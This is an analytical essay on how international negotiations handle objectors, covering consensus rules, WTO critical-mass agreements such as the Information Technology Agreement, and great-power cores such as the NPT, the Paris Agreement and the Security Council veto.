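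Negotiators can also seek consensus first and vote only if that fails. The WTO's rules allow this, but its members do not use the option. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that members should work towards consensus under the "visible shadow of a vote", because consensus favours the status quo and some members can sustain a veto more easily than others. A state that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle for a concession first, but only if it believes somebody will call the vote.

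The WTO also uses consensus in reverse. A ruling in a trade dispute stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under the GATT, losing states could veto rulings, and only two-fifths of rulings for the complaining country led to full compliance, according to research that Bearce and colleagues cite. The WTO rule removed that veto, but appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus. The United States repeatedly blocked appointments, and by December 2019 the appeals body had only one of the three judges it needs to hear a case.

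### Five states and one text

Suppose five states with equal emissions are negotiating a single percentage cut for everyone. State A will accept at most 50 percent, B 40, C 30, D 20 and E 5. A 1 percent cut by one state counts as one point.

| Members | Highest cut they all accept | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 points |
| A and B | 40% | 80 points |
| A, B and C | 30% | 90 points |
| A, B, C and D | 20% | 80 points |
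| All five | 5% | 25 points |

Consensus among all five yields 25 points of emissions cuts, because E objects to anything above 5 percent. A, B and C could cut 90 points on their own, assuming that they would cut just as much without the other two and that D and E would not respond by emitting more. If D and E increased their combined emissions by more than 65 points, the treaty among three would reduce total emissions by less than the weak treaty among five.

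If three votes could bind everyone, A, B and C could impose 30 percent on all five states, for a total of 150 points. If D and E could stay out after losing the vote, the total would be 90. Now suppose negotiators can vote if consensus fails, and four states can adopt a text for those willing to join. E can't stop the others from agreeing to 20 percent, but they might offer it a 5 percent target in return for joining, which would raise the total from 80 to 85.

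The five states could also total more than 25 points without giving up consensus. If each accepted its own maximum, the total would be 145, but every state would then have a reason to understate its maximum.

Side payments could also make a deeper cut acceptable. Suppose a 20 percent cut would leave E $45 million worse off than no treaty, while raising the uniform cut from 5 to 20 percent would make the other four $120 million better off in total. They could pay E $45 million and still gain. All five would then cut by 20 percent, for a total of 100 points.

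An issue package can do the same without a cash payment. If E would gain $50 million from selling more farm goods to the other four, they could put lower farm tariffs and the 20 percent cut in the same text, and E would not block it. But a state unhappy with any item can hold up the whole package.

The others could also make E's fallback worse. If they threatened to go ahead without E and impose tariffs that cost it $60 million, E would prefer the 20 percent cut, which costs it only $45 million, and would not object. The result would again be 100 points by consensus, but E would be worse off than if the talks had never started.

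Consensus can also produce no text, because states that want a stronger text can object too. If A would rather have no treaty than a cut of less than 20 percent, no uniform cut is acceptable to both A and E. A might take this position because a weak treaty would reduce the pressure for a better one.

### How powerful states get their consensus

The legal scholar Richard Steinberg argues that powerful states have used threats like the one against E to conclude world trade talks. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), his study of the GATT and WTO, distinguishes bargaining by the rules, which produces a roughly balanced outcome that makes nobody worse off, from bargaining by power, in which strong states bring in pressure from outside the rules and may leave some members worse off. Steinberg finds that governments launched trade rounds by the rules but closed them, when binding obligations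 are set, by power. He calls consensus in this system "organized hypocrisy" because it preserves the appearance of equality among very unequal states.

The main threat in trade talks is to close a market, so a state's bargaining power depends on the size of its market. Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, estimates that the United States produced about 65 percent of members' combined output in GATT's early years. By 1973 its share was below 40 percent and the European Community's was above 20 percent. The two began to consult regularly, often with Canada and Japan, and the four then presented their decisions to the other members as more or less settled. Because these four controlled the agenda, smaller states could object to a text but had little chance to write it.

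The clearest example is a plan that American and European negotiators called "the power play" in 1991. The 1947 GATT obliged them to give every member the lowest tariffs they gave to anyone. They agreed to withdraw from it and sign a new agreement with the same substance, but to extend its benefits only to countries that accepted all the WTO's multilateral agreements. Most developing countries had previously refused several of these. If they still refused, they would lose the GATT's tariff guarantee in the two largest markets.

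Wolfe gives a more favourable account of the same package. Developing countries accepted rules on investment and intellectual property in return for new rules in other areas, and the United States did not get the abolition of farm subsidies it had initially demanded. The two accounts are compatible, since a package can offer every member something and still come with a threat. But it is hard to tell how much the benefits and the threat each contributed to members' acceptance. Wolfe asks how an observer can know why nobody objects when governments do not have to give reasons.

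The same tactics failed in the Doha Round, which members began in 2001 and effectively abandoned in 2015. Steinberg gives two main reasons why the United States and the European Community could not repeat them. Developing countries had learned to take common positions on many issues at once, so nobody could split them with an offer on one issue. The two powers had also signed many separate trade agreements, which guaranteed their partners access whatever happened at the WTO.

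The second reason can explain only part of the deadlock. By Steinberg's count, the American agreements covered 15 countries and less than a third of American trade, and neither Brazil nor India, two of the leading opponents in the round, had one. The size of their markets is a better explanation, because it made a threat to exclude them more costly to carry out. Some governments have since pursued trade deals in smaller groups.

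### When states went around an objector

Governments can also take a blocked text to a body that votes. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, spent more than two years negotiating a ban on nuclear test explosions. India blocked the result in August 1996 because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament and objected to a clause that made entry into force depend on India's ratification. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

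The Assembly could adopt the treaty without India but could not bring it into force. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, so each of them still has a veto. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and did not sign, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. More than 25 years later, it had still not entered into force.

The vote did lose India, a necessary party, but waiting in Geneva would probably not have won it over, since the nuclear powers would not accept a timetable. The vote also saved a worldwide system for detecting tests and a ban with no exception for small explosions. In the 25 years after 1998, only North Korea carried out a declared nuclear test. It is unclear how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because the five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing before the Assembly voted.

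In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria similarly blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, at the end of a UN conference. Five days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. It entered into force in December 2014 and has more than 110 parties.

The treaty probably lost little by going ahead without the three objectors, because a text that satisfied them would have had to leave their own arms deals largely unrestricted. The more serious gaps are Russia and the United States, the two largest arms exporters at the time. Russia abstained and never joined, and the United States signed but never ratified. The vote also did not make the treaty deeper, because the Assembly, as in 1996, adopted a text that negotiators had already shaped to win consensus.

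The members of the UN climate convention decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. In Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the proposed agreement because it wanted a stronger text, complaining that this one would allow far too much warming. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity and declared the text adopted. The agreement set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C, brought countries' emission pledges into the UN process and established a fund for developing countries.

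The ruling saved a modest agreement that nearly everyone else wanted. It did not add depth, since the pledges were voluntary and Bolivia had asked for more demanding terms. The agreement did not lose a necessary party, because Bolivia produced well under 1 percent of the world's emissions and stayed in the convention.

Chairs take a bigger risk when they overrule a powerful state. At the 2012 climate conference in Doha, the chair pushed through decisions despite Russia's protest. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine held up the agenda of one of the convention's main working bodies throughout a two-week session.

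### Autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked its November 2026 conference to start negotiating rules on weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted wide support halfway through the week in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

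The table follows Magnus Løvold's account of how the proposal shrank, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

| Stage of the conference | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
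| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly refused the word "negotiate" until the end, and its delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing it to accept negotiations of any kind. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding.

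Løvold calls this a lowest-common-denominator outcome, which is mostly fair, but the final wording goes slightly further than the previous mandate. In 2023, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), states had asked an expert group only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. Somebody proposed the same phrase on the Thursday, so the opponents may have given up a little too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

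The treaty's supporters had no way to penalize Russia within the convention for refusing. They could negotiate elsewhere, as Løvold recommends, but threatening to do so puts little pressure on a government that does not want a treaty and would not have to join one.

### Plastics

The negotiations on plastic pollution have stalled partly because either side can refuse a deal. They began in 2022 with a two-year timeline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Rounds in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025 ended without agreement. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, as KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports. The European Union says it can't accept a treaty that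 deals only with waste. If both sides keep to these positions, any text weak enough for the oil producers will be too weak for the EU.

The draft rules of procedure provide for a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but governments never agreed to that provision. At talks in Paris in 2023, they spent much of the session arguing about it and then recorded that they disagreed. A chair who called a vote would therefore face a second dispute over whether the vote was valid.

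Julio Cordano of Chile, who became chair in February 2026, has sought a compromise through informal meetings, including one in Nairobi that *Traité plastique* (Jennifer D., 2026) dates to 30 June to 3 July. In early December he released a revised negotiating guide with optional wording that would exclude either the production of new plastic or the level of production from the treaty. Cordano defends the guide by saying that everybody must be able to accept the final treaty. Environmental groups objected strongly, and Ocean Conservancy, in *A Gut Punch*, expects the guide to become the basis for the next round. As of 5 December 2026, governments had not agreed on any treaty text, and formal negotiations were due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

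### Is the objector worth keeping?

The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the states whose conduct matters involved. If 100 countries limited plastic production and the big oil producers did not, factories could expand in the countries without limits. A ban on autonomous weapons among states that were unlikely to build them would leave Russia and the United States free to continue developing them. The ban might still discourage those two countries by making such weapons less respectable, but nobody can be confident of that in advance.

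Consensus may also change what governments want. Wolfe, who interviewed more than 50 senior WTO officials and ambassadors, argues that members who have to persuade everyone exchange reasons as well as concessions, and are more likely to see the resulting rules as legitimate. In the autonomous weapons talks, however, years of discussion did not persuade Russia to accept even the word "negotiate".

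Keeping a state in the negotiations also doesn't guarantee that it will join the treaty. The United States made consensus a condition of taking part in the arms trade negotiations and opposed full coverage of ammunition, which the final text covers only in part. It then failed to ratify the treaty. Such concessions weaken a treaty for everyone and gain nothing if the state they were meant for stays out.

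A weak text can achieve less than a strong one even if it persuades a large objector to join. In the five-state example, E would have to emit more than 14 times as much as each of the others, or over three-quarters of the total, before a 5 percent cut by all five achieved more than a 30 percent cut by A, B and C. The case for waiting is much stronger if A, B and C will cut their emissions only if E does too. This kind of condition is common in arms control, where a government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have done the same.

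## How do critical-mass trade agreements let some states go further?

WTO members can sometimes cut trade barriers further than others would accept, without the others' consent, if they share the benefits with them. They usually have to share because the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule requires each member to treat every other member as well as it treats its most favoured trading partner. If Japan abolishes its tariff on Korean computers, it must also abolish its tariff on Indian ones, whatever India charges on Japanese computers. The main exception is for preferential trade agreements, whose members may keep the benefits to themselves.

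Only some WTO members sign a plurilateral agreement, and only they take on its obligations. *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2017) distinguishes two kinds. Open agreements benefit every WTO member, while exclusive, or closed, agreements benefit only signatories.

The best-known closed agreement covers government procurement. Its signatories let each other's companies compete for certain public contracts above a set value, and companies from other countries have no right to bid. At the end of 2016 it had 47 members, including 28 European Union states. Most other countries have not joined despite this exclusion. In *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization*, Hoekman, Winters and Ayele (2021) explain that many governments want to keep favouring local suppliers, and that many developing countries have few companies able to win contracts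 abroad.

### When are free riders tolerable?

Governments in trade talks tend to count other countries' tariff cuts as gains and their own as losses, although their own cuts also make imports cheaper for their consumers. Counting this way makes it possible to work out how many free riders a group can tolerate.

Suppose world trade in a product is worth $1,000 billion a year, and a group of countries accounts for a share s of both exports and imports. Trade is spread evenly, so a share s of the group's exports goes to other members. Each government values $100 of newly duty-free exports at $10 and counts $100 of newly duty-free imports as a cost of $8.

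Members export 1,000s in total, of which 1,000s² goes to each other and becomes duty-free. Under the MFN rule they must open all their imports, worth 1,000s, including those from outsiders. In billions of dollars, their net gain is

0.10 × 1,000s² − 0.08 × 1,000s = 1,000s(0.10s − 0.08)

This is positive only if s is above 0.8. In a closed agreement, members would open only their imports from each other, so the net gain would be 20s², which is positive for a group of any size.

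| Group's share of trade | Exports that become duty-free | Imports opened to everyone | Net gain, open agreement | Net gain, closed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $490bn | $700bn | −$7bn | $9.8bn |
| 80% | $640bn | $800bn | 0 | $12.8bn |
| 90% | $810bn | $900bn | $9bn | $16.2bn |
| 100% | $1,000bn | $1,000bn | $20bn | $20bn |

The critical mass is the share of world trade that an open agreement must cover to be worthwhile for the group. In this example, it is just above 80 percent. It would be lower if governments were less reluctant to open their own markets. If opening them cost $5 per $100 of imports, any share over half would be enough. Adlung and Mamdouh report that real agreements normally require about 80 or 90 percent of the market.

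A worthwhile agreement can fail if each country hopes the others will go ahead without it. Suppose countries with 92 percent of trade are ready to sign, including one with 5 percent. That country would gain $0.6 billion by signing, but $4.35 billion if it stayed out and the others went ahead. If the agreement takes effect only at 90 percent coverage, the country would gain nothing by staying out, because coverage would fall to 87 percent. The rule keeps large traders in this way, but some small ones can still free ride. A country with 1 percent of trade could stay out and coverage would remain above 90 percent.

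### The Information Technology Agreement

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) used a rule of this kind. Fourteen parties, including the United States, Japan, Korea, Indonesia and Turkey, announced it in Singapore in December 1996, in the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996). The WTO counts 29 founding participants because it counts the fifteen member states of the European Communities separately and includes Liechtenstein, for which Switzerland signed. The participants promised to abolish tariffs on products such as computers, semiconductors and telephone equipment in four steps between July 1997 and January 2000.

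The founders already accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in these products, but they made the cuts conditional on participants accounting for approximately 90 percent by 1 April 1997. The WTO's staff would calculate that share from the latest trade data. If it fell somewhat short, the participants could still decide to go ahead. Each participant also had to show the others exactly how it would change its tariffs, and they reviewed these plans by consensus.

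Ten more countries joined in time, raising coverage to 92.5 percent of the trade, according to Adlung and Mamdouh. Any participant with more than about 2.5 percent of the trade could then have pushed the total below 90 percent by withdrawing. The participants also needed a bargain outside the sector, because the European side reportedly would not agree until the United States opened its market to more imported liquor.

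Membership later grew to 82, representing about 97 percent of trade, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page. The newcomers accepted the same goal of zero tariffs, so the agreement became broader without becoming shallower. It also seems to have increased exports and production. Hoekman and colleagues cite research that found a strong positive effect on both by comparing the covered products with similar uncovered ones. The countries studied joined mainly because wider trade deals pushed them to, which makes it less likely that they joined because they already expected to export more.

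Updating the agreement was harder because participants could add products to the original list only by consensus. Technology had changed, and in 2012 some participants began negotiating a separate expansion. In July 2015 they agreed on 201 more products, including new semiconductors, satellites and medical scanners. Gulf Times reported that five of the 54 negotiating members (Taiwan, Turkey, Thailand, Colombia and Mauritius) did not sign up at first, which left the deal short of 90 percent.

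The participants concluded the expansion in Nairobi that December. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's (2015) summary of the WTO's announcement, 53 members with about 90 percent of trade in the products covered had agreed to abolish tariffs on them. The products were worth more than $1.3 trillion a year. All 162 WTO members at the time would get duty-free access to the 53 members' markets for these products. The Congressional Research Service noted that Turkey, a founder of the original agreement, stayed out. The expansion was deeper than the original agreement but had fewer members, and those that wanted to go further did not have to wait for the rest.

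### Why did the Environmental Goods Agreement fail?

In 2014, fourteen WTO members tried to do the same for environmental goods, which are products that help protect the environment. The talks grew to 18 participants representing 46 WTO members, including the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. The participants aimed to agree by the end of 2016 to reduce or abolish tariffs on a long list of products, and to extend the benefits to every WTO member. They failed to agree in early December 2016, and the negotiations never recovered.

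Hoekman and colleagues think the participants had something like a critical mass, so outsiders were not the main obstacle. They say each participant tried to protect its own high tariffs while opening foreign markets for its exports. In the arithmetic above, every member has the same balance of exports and imports. But a country that mostly imports a product can lose from an agreement even at 100 percent coverage, unless the list includes enough of what it exports.

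Negotiators could agree on a list of information technology products more easily than on a list of environmental goods. The Oireachtas (1997), Ireland's parliament, recorded that industry had driven the original information technology agreement. Computer makers import components as well as selling finished machines, so a government that taxes imported chips raises its own manufacturers' costs. Environmental goods have less in common. A country that exports one of them may have no use for cheaper imports of another, and governments can keep arguing about what belongs on the list.

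Hoekman and colleagues also blame the poor atmosphere among WTO members. That can't explain much of the difference, since several of the same large traders had completed the technology expansion only a year earlier.

### Whose permission does a smaller group need?

WTO members are free to negotiate in small groups, but they can add a plurilateral agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty "exclusively by consensus", so any member can block one. The requirement protects outsiders, because a closed agreement takes away their right to equal treatment. It also means that governments can exclude free riders only if the free riders don't object. The procurement agreement avoided this requirement because it dated from 1979 and was already in place when the WTO began.

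The technology agreement needed no such permission because participants wrote their lower tariffs into their own schedules, the lists of binding commitments that each WTO member has. Other members can object to a change in a schedule if it reduces their rights, but they would struggle to show that a lower tariff does.

Services schedules are more flexible, because members can use them for promises about domestic regulation as well as market access. A member circulates its proposed additions, and affected members have 45 days to object, according to IELP Blog's *Scheduling Is the Ace in the Hole* (2025). In the 1990s, governments used schedules to spread a set of telecommunications rules, including one requiring an independent regulator, and 82 members had adopted the set by 2021. A later group used schedules to adopt rules on how governments license and regulate service providers, so it did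 not need to add a new agreement to Annex 4.

Schedules are less suitable for subjects that WTO agreements do not already cover. Hoekman and colleagues conclude that a new agreement is then the cleanest solution, but this requires consensus even if the agreement is open. That requirement has been a problem for two recent agreements.

### Investment and e-commerce

Both agreements came out of joint statement initiatives, negotiations that groups of WTO members launched from 2017 because talks among the whole membership had stalled.

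The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement is meant to make rules for foreign investors clearer and official procedures simpler. It does not require governments to admit investors or let investors sue them. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, its participants asked again to add it to Annex 4. South Africa and Türkiye had dropped their objections, but India blocked the request. Geneva Watch (2026) counted 165 of the 166 members in favour, which is probably too high. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported support from around 130, and the rest of the 165 may simply not have objected.

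The Agreement on Electronic Commerce sets basic rules for digital trade. Its negotiators finished the text in 2024 and asked in February and December 2025 to add it to Annex 4, without success. In Yaoundé, 66 members decided to apply it among themselves in the meantime. They account for about 70 percent of global trade, according to a joint statement by Australia, Japan and Singapore published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2026). Kanth (2026) notes in *MC14* that the United States had pressed for these talks in 2017 but did not join.

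The interim arrangement started a new dispute. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives ratifications. In July, India and Pakistan asked what authority she had to do this for an agreement the members had not approved. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan did not object to the agreement's substance, and that Singapore and China defended the arrangement. The United States renewed the criticism in October, and the European Union sided with Okonjo-Iweala, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

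As of early December 2026, neither agreement had been added to Annex 4. The investment agreement had 131 backers, including 94 developing countries. The e-commerce agreement had 67 participants, who could apply it once they completed their domestic procedures. The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028.

### The objections and the replies

India and South Africa led the opposition to the joint initiatives, arguing that a subgroup cannot make new WTO rules without every member's consent. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, said adding the investment agreement would risk "eroding the functional limits of the WTO", as Asianet Newsable's *WTO MC14* reports.

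Third World Network, an advocacy group that shares many of these concerns, argues that earlier plurilateral agreements set no precedent for writing new rules into schedules. In its view, the whole membership approved all of them except the technology agreement, which only cut tariffs on particular products. Adlung and Mamdouh reply that the full membership adopted the 1990s services deals for political reasons, not because the law required it. This is a good answer for services, because their schedules have room for regulatory promises. It does not support the case for the investment agreement, whose participants did ask for consensus.

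Critics also worry about what happens to countries that stay out. Third World Network quotes Australian officials telling their parliament that initiatives with enough members could become "new de facto trade rules". A country that joins later must accept rules it did not help write. Any country can usually take part in the talks, but small delegations struggle to attend them all, and several complained in October about the number of meetings on WTO reform alone.

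Hoekman and colleagues respond that blocking plurilateral agreements will not bring back agreement among all members. Governments will instead make preferential deals elsewhere, in which outsiders will have no say. Countries that can stay out of an agreement also have less reason to veto it. They concede that keen members lose some of their power to get reluctant ones to join.

In the investment case, India's critics also argue that it is blocking reforms it has already made at home (Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, St. Martin News Network; Mehta 2026, *India’s WTO Paradox*). But having made those reforms does not remove India's concern about precedent. If willing members can add agreements whenever they like, India loses a veto that it could trade for something it wants, such as concessions on agriculture. Srivastava, a former Indian trade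 official, thinks the block helped to defend consensus but warns India against being seen to stand alone (2026, *WTO’s MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines*).

India may be softening its opposition to plurilateral agreements. In September it proposed principles for developing safeguards, after which members might accept such agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the safeguards and that experts disagree about whether India's position has changed. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group also criticises plurilateral agreements, yet two-thirds of its members have joined the one on investment, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

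### What a critical mass requires

A coverage threshold works only if the participants can measure coverage. Customs authorities record trade in computers and chips by product code, so the WTO's staff could tell the technology negotiators whether they had reached 90 percent. The 70 percent figure for the e-commerce agreement is much less informative because it is the members' share of all global trade, not of the digital trade that the rules affect. Precise measurement matters less for an agreement on regulation, since a country may benefit from clear rules for online contracts even if few others adopt them.

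The activity an agreement covers must also be concentrated in a few members. Fourteen parties were enough to cover over 80 percent of trade in information technology. If all 166 of today's WTO members had equal shares, a 90 percent threshold would require 150 of them, and the talks would hardly differ from a negotiation among all members.

Finally, members must still gain even though outsiders share the benefits. Free riders on a tariff agreement sell more to the members, but the members keep the access they have given each other. An agreement that restricts an activity is more vulnerable because the activity can move to countries outside it, as CFC production might have done without the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A group that covers 90 percent of an activity when it signs could cover much less a few years later, so its members would also need to consider where the activity could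 move.

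## What happens when a few great powers lead inside a universal institution?

The countries that abolished tariffs on computers could act without any new promises from the rest of the WTO. Great powers often want promises from everybody, so a few of them form a minilateral core, which settles the main terms and then takes them to an institution that includes nearly every state. If this works, many states accept terms that only a few had to negotiate.

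### Kahler and Naím

In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, the political scientist Miles Kahler (1992) argued that much postwar cooperation worked this way. The United States promoted institutions that almost any country could join on modest conditions, but it did much of the serious bargaining with a few Atlantic partners. In *Minilateralism*, Tirkey (2021) calls this "disguised" minilateralism. The GATT bargaining that Steinberg describes is an example.

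Kahler thought large negotiations could work. When developing countries insisted on a real say, as in the law of the sea talks of the 1970s, governments managed the large number of participants by forming blocs and leaving much of the drafting to small committees.

In *Minilateralism* (2009), Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, called agreement among nearly 200 countries a "fool's errand" and proposed inviting only as many countries as needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem. He put this "magic number" at about 20 for climate change, since the 20 largest polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. The climate number is inexact. Naím gave the ten largest polluters as an example in a 2013 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, and Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, found proposals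 for climate groups of two to twenty members.

Falkner accepts that small groups bargain more easily, because they have fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike, and because negotiators who meet in private have less reason to posture. But a smaller group does not change what governments want, so on this view a core will add depth only where its own members want it. The early GATT powers all expected to gain from freer trade, whereas the big emitters shared a short-term interest in avoiding expensive cuts. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, a small climate group that the Bush administration started, closed after five years with little discernible effect on emissions.

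### How two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union presented rival drafts in 1965. They disagreed mainly about an American plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO allies, including West Germany, would help run. After the United States dropped the plan, the two governments worked out shared wording in private, much as they had with Britain over the 1963 test ban.

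On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they chaired together. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed whether Euratom, Western Europe's nuclear agency, could inspect its own members. Other governments then pressed for changes, first in Geneva and later in the UN General Assembly.

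| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Final treaty, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | An aim in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop it | The same right, plus a duty to help others where possible |
| Inspections | Blank | Compulsory, but only for states without nuclear weapons |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision on extending it |
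| Reviews | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority wants them |

Mexico proposed the article on disarmament. Its version was stronger and named particular agreements, such as a ban on all nuclear tests. Italy pressed for a limit on the treaty's duration. The superpowers refused to promise in the treaty that they would never use nuclear weapons against members that had none. They and Britain instead offered a vaguer Security Council resolution about helping victims of nuclear attack.

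The Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Some of the most important states took years to join. West Germany ratified in 1975, Japan in 1976, and France and China only in 1992. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty.

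Most of the treaty's depth is in its obligations on states without nuclear weapons. The superpowers gave up the right to transfer such weapons to other countries, which neither was eager to do anyway. Luxembourg gave up almost nothing by promising not to acquire them, but Sweden had done serious research on a bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record on proliferation impressive by historical standards, since far fewer countries have the weapons than analysts feared. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and pressure also helped keep allies from acquiring them.

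The negotiations do not fit the usual tradeoff between breadth and depth. To attract members, the core accepted more obligations on disarmament and sharing technology without weakening the central ban. However, these obligations had no deadlines or penalties, so they were easy to accept.

### Why Copenhagen failed and Paris did not

In December 2009, two weeks of UN talks in Copenhagen failed to produce a climate treaty. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. It recognised that warming should stay below 2°C, invited countries to list emission pledges of their own choosing, and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. President Obama announced the deal to reporters before many delegations had seen it. Several governments, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Tuvalu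 and Sudan, objected in the closing session, and the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

Falkner thinks the small group made progress only because it avoided the hardest question, how to divide the cuts among the main emitters. The small group's method failed more badly than the substance of its accord, most of which the Cancún conference adopted a year later.

The United States and China acted much earlier ahead of the Paris conference of December 2015. After nine months of bilateral talks, they announced their targets in November 2014. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two did not present other governments with a finished agreement. By the time the Paris conference opened, more than 180 countries had submitted their own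 targets, whereas fewer than 40 had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol.

The Paris Agreement requires every member to submit a new target every five years and to report on its progress. These procedures are deeper than those of the Copenhagen Accord, and they apply to China as well as to rich countries. Small island states obtained a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C and an article on damage from climate change, although the accompanying decision rules out using that article to claim compensation. Only Iran, Libya and Yemen have never ratified the agreement.

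The core powers also kept out terms they did not want. No country has a legal duty to meet its target. On the final day, the American delegation rejected a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts, and the chair changed the word to "should". This fits Falkner's view that the big emitters mainly wanted the freedom to set their own level of ambition, which the full conference could give them as easily as a small group could.

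It is hard to say how much the 2014 announcement achieved. It may have changed little in the United States and China, because the Obama administration had already proposed limits on power plants that June and China had its own reasons to burn less coal, including filthy air in its cities. Its effect on other governments was probably larger, because they could no longer cite inaction by the two biggest emitters as a reason not to act. Falkner, writing before the Paris conference, reported that many people thought the announcement improved the chances of success. But the Paris agreement asked for less than the binding treaty that many had expected in Copenhagen, so it might have passed without the announcement.

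### The price of the veto

The UN Charter gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent seats on the Security Council. Ten elected members serve two-year terms. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, so the five permanent members need the support of at least four elected members even when they all agree. Any permanent member can block a decision by voting against it, except on procedural matters.

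American, British and Soviet leaders agreed on the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, before fifty states met in San Francisco to complete the Charter. Australia led an attempt to remove the veto from decisions about settling disputes peacefully. The attempt failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, because the great powers had made clear that there would be no organisation without the veto. Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of delegates to make the point.

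In return for accepting this, smaller states got a General Assembly that can discuss almost any international question and a Charter that recognises a right of collective self-defence, which Latin American governments wanted for their regional security arrangements.

United Nations members have made an unusually deep commitment for an organisation of 193 states. All of them have agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including sanctions, even when they have no seat on it. The permanent members are the exception, since each can veto any action against itself.

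Defenders of the veto point to the League of Nations, which the United States never joined and which Germany and Japan left. None of the five permanent members has left the UN. The veto is probably one reason, although a great power could also remain a member and ignore the UN.

### Whose interests does a core protect?

All three cores placed lighter obligations on themselves than they could have. This imbalance may get worse once the other states have committed themselves. The NPT's 25-year limit gave states without nuclear weapons a chance to bargain again in 1995. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for promises about disarmament and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They have had much less leverage since. At the 2015 review conference, the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on the Middle East zone (Arms Control Association,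 *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

Chatham House reports that at the 2026 review conference, the five recognised nuclear powers forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The UN's comparison of the drafts shows that the final one also dropped criticism of the expansion of arsenals, as well as the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The five disagreed bitterly about Iran and Ukraine, but they shared an interest in weakening these passages.

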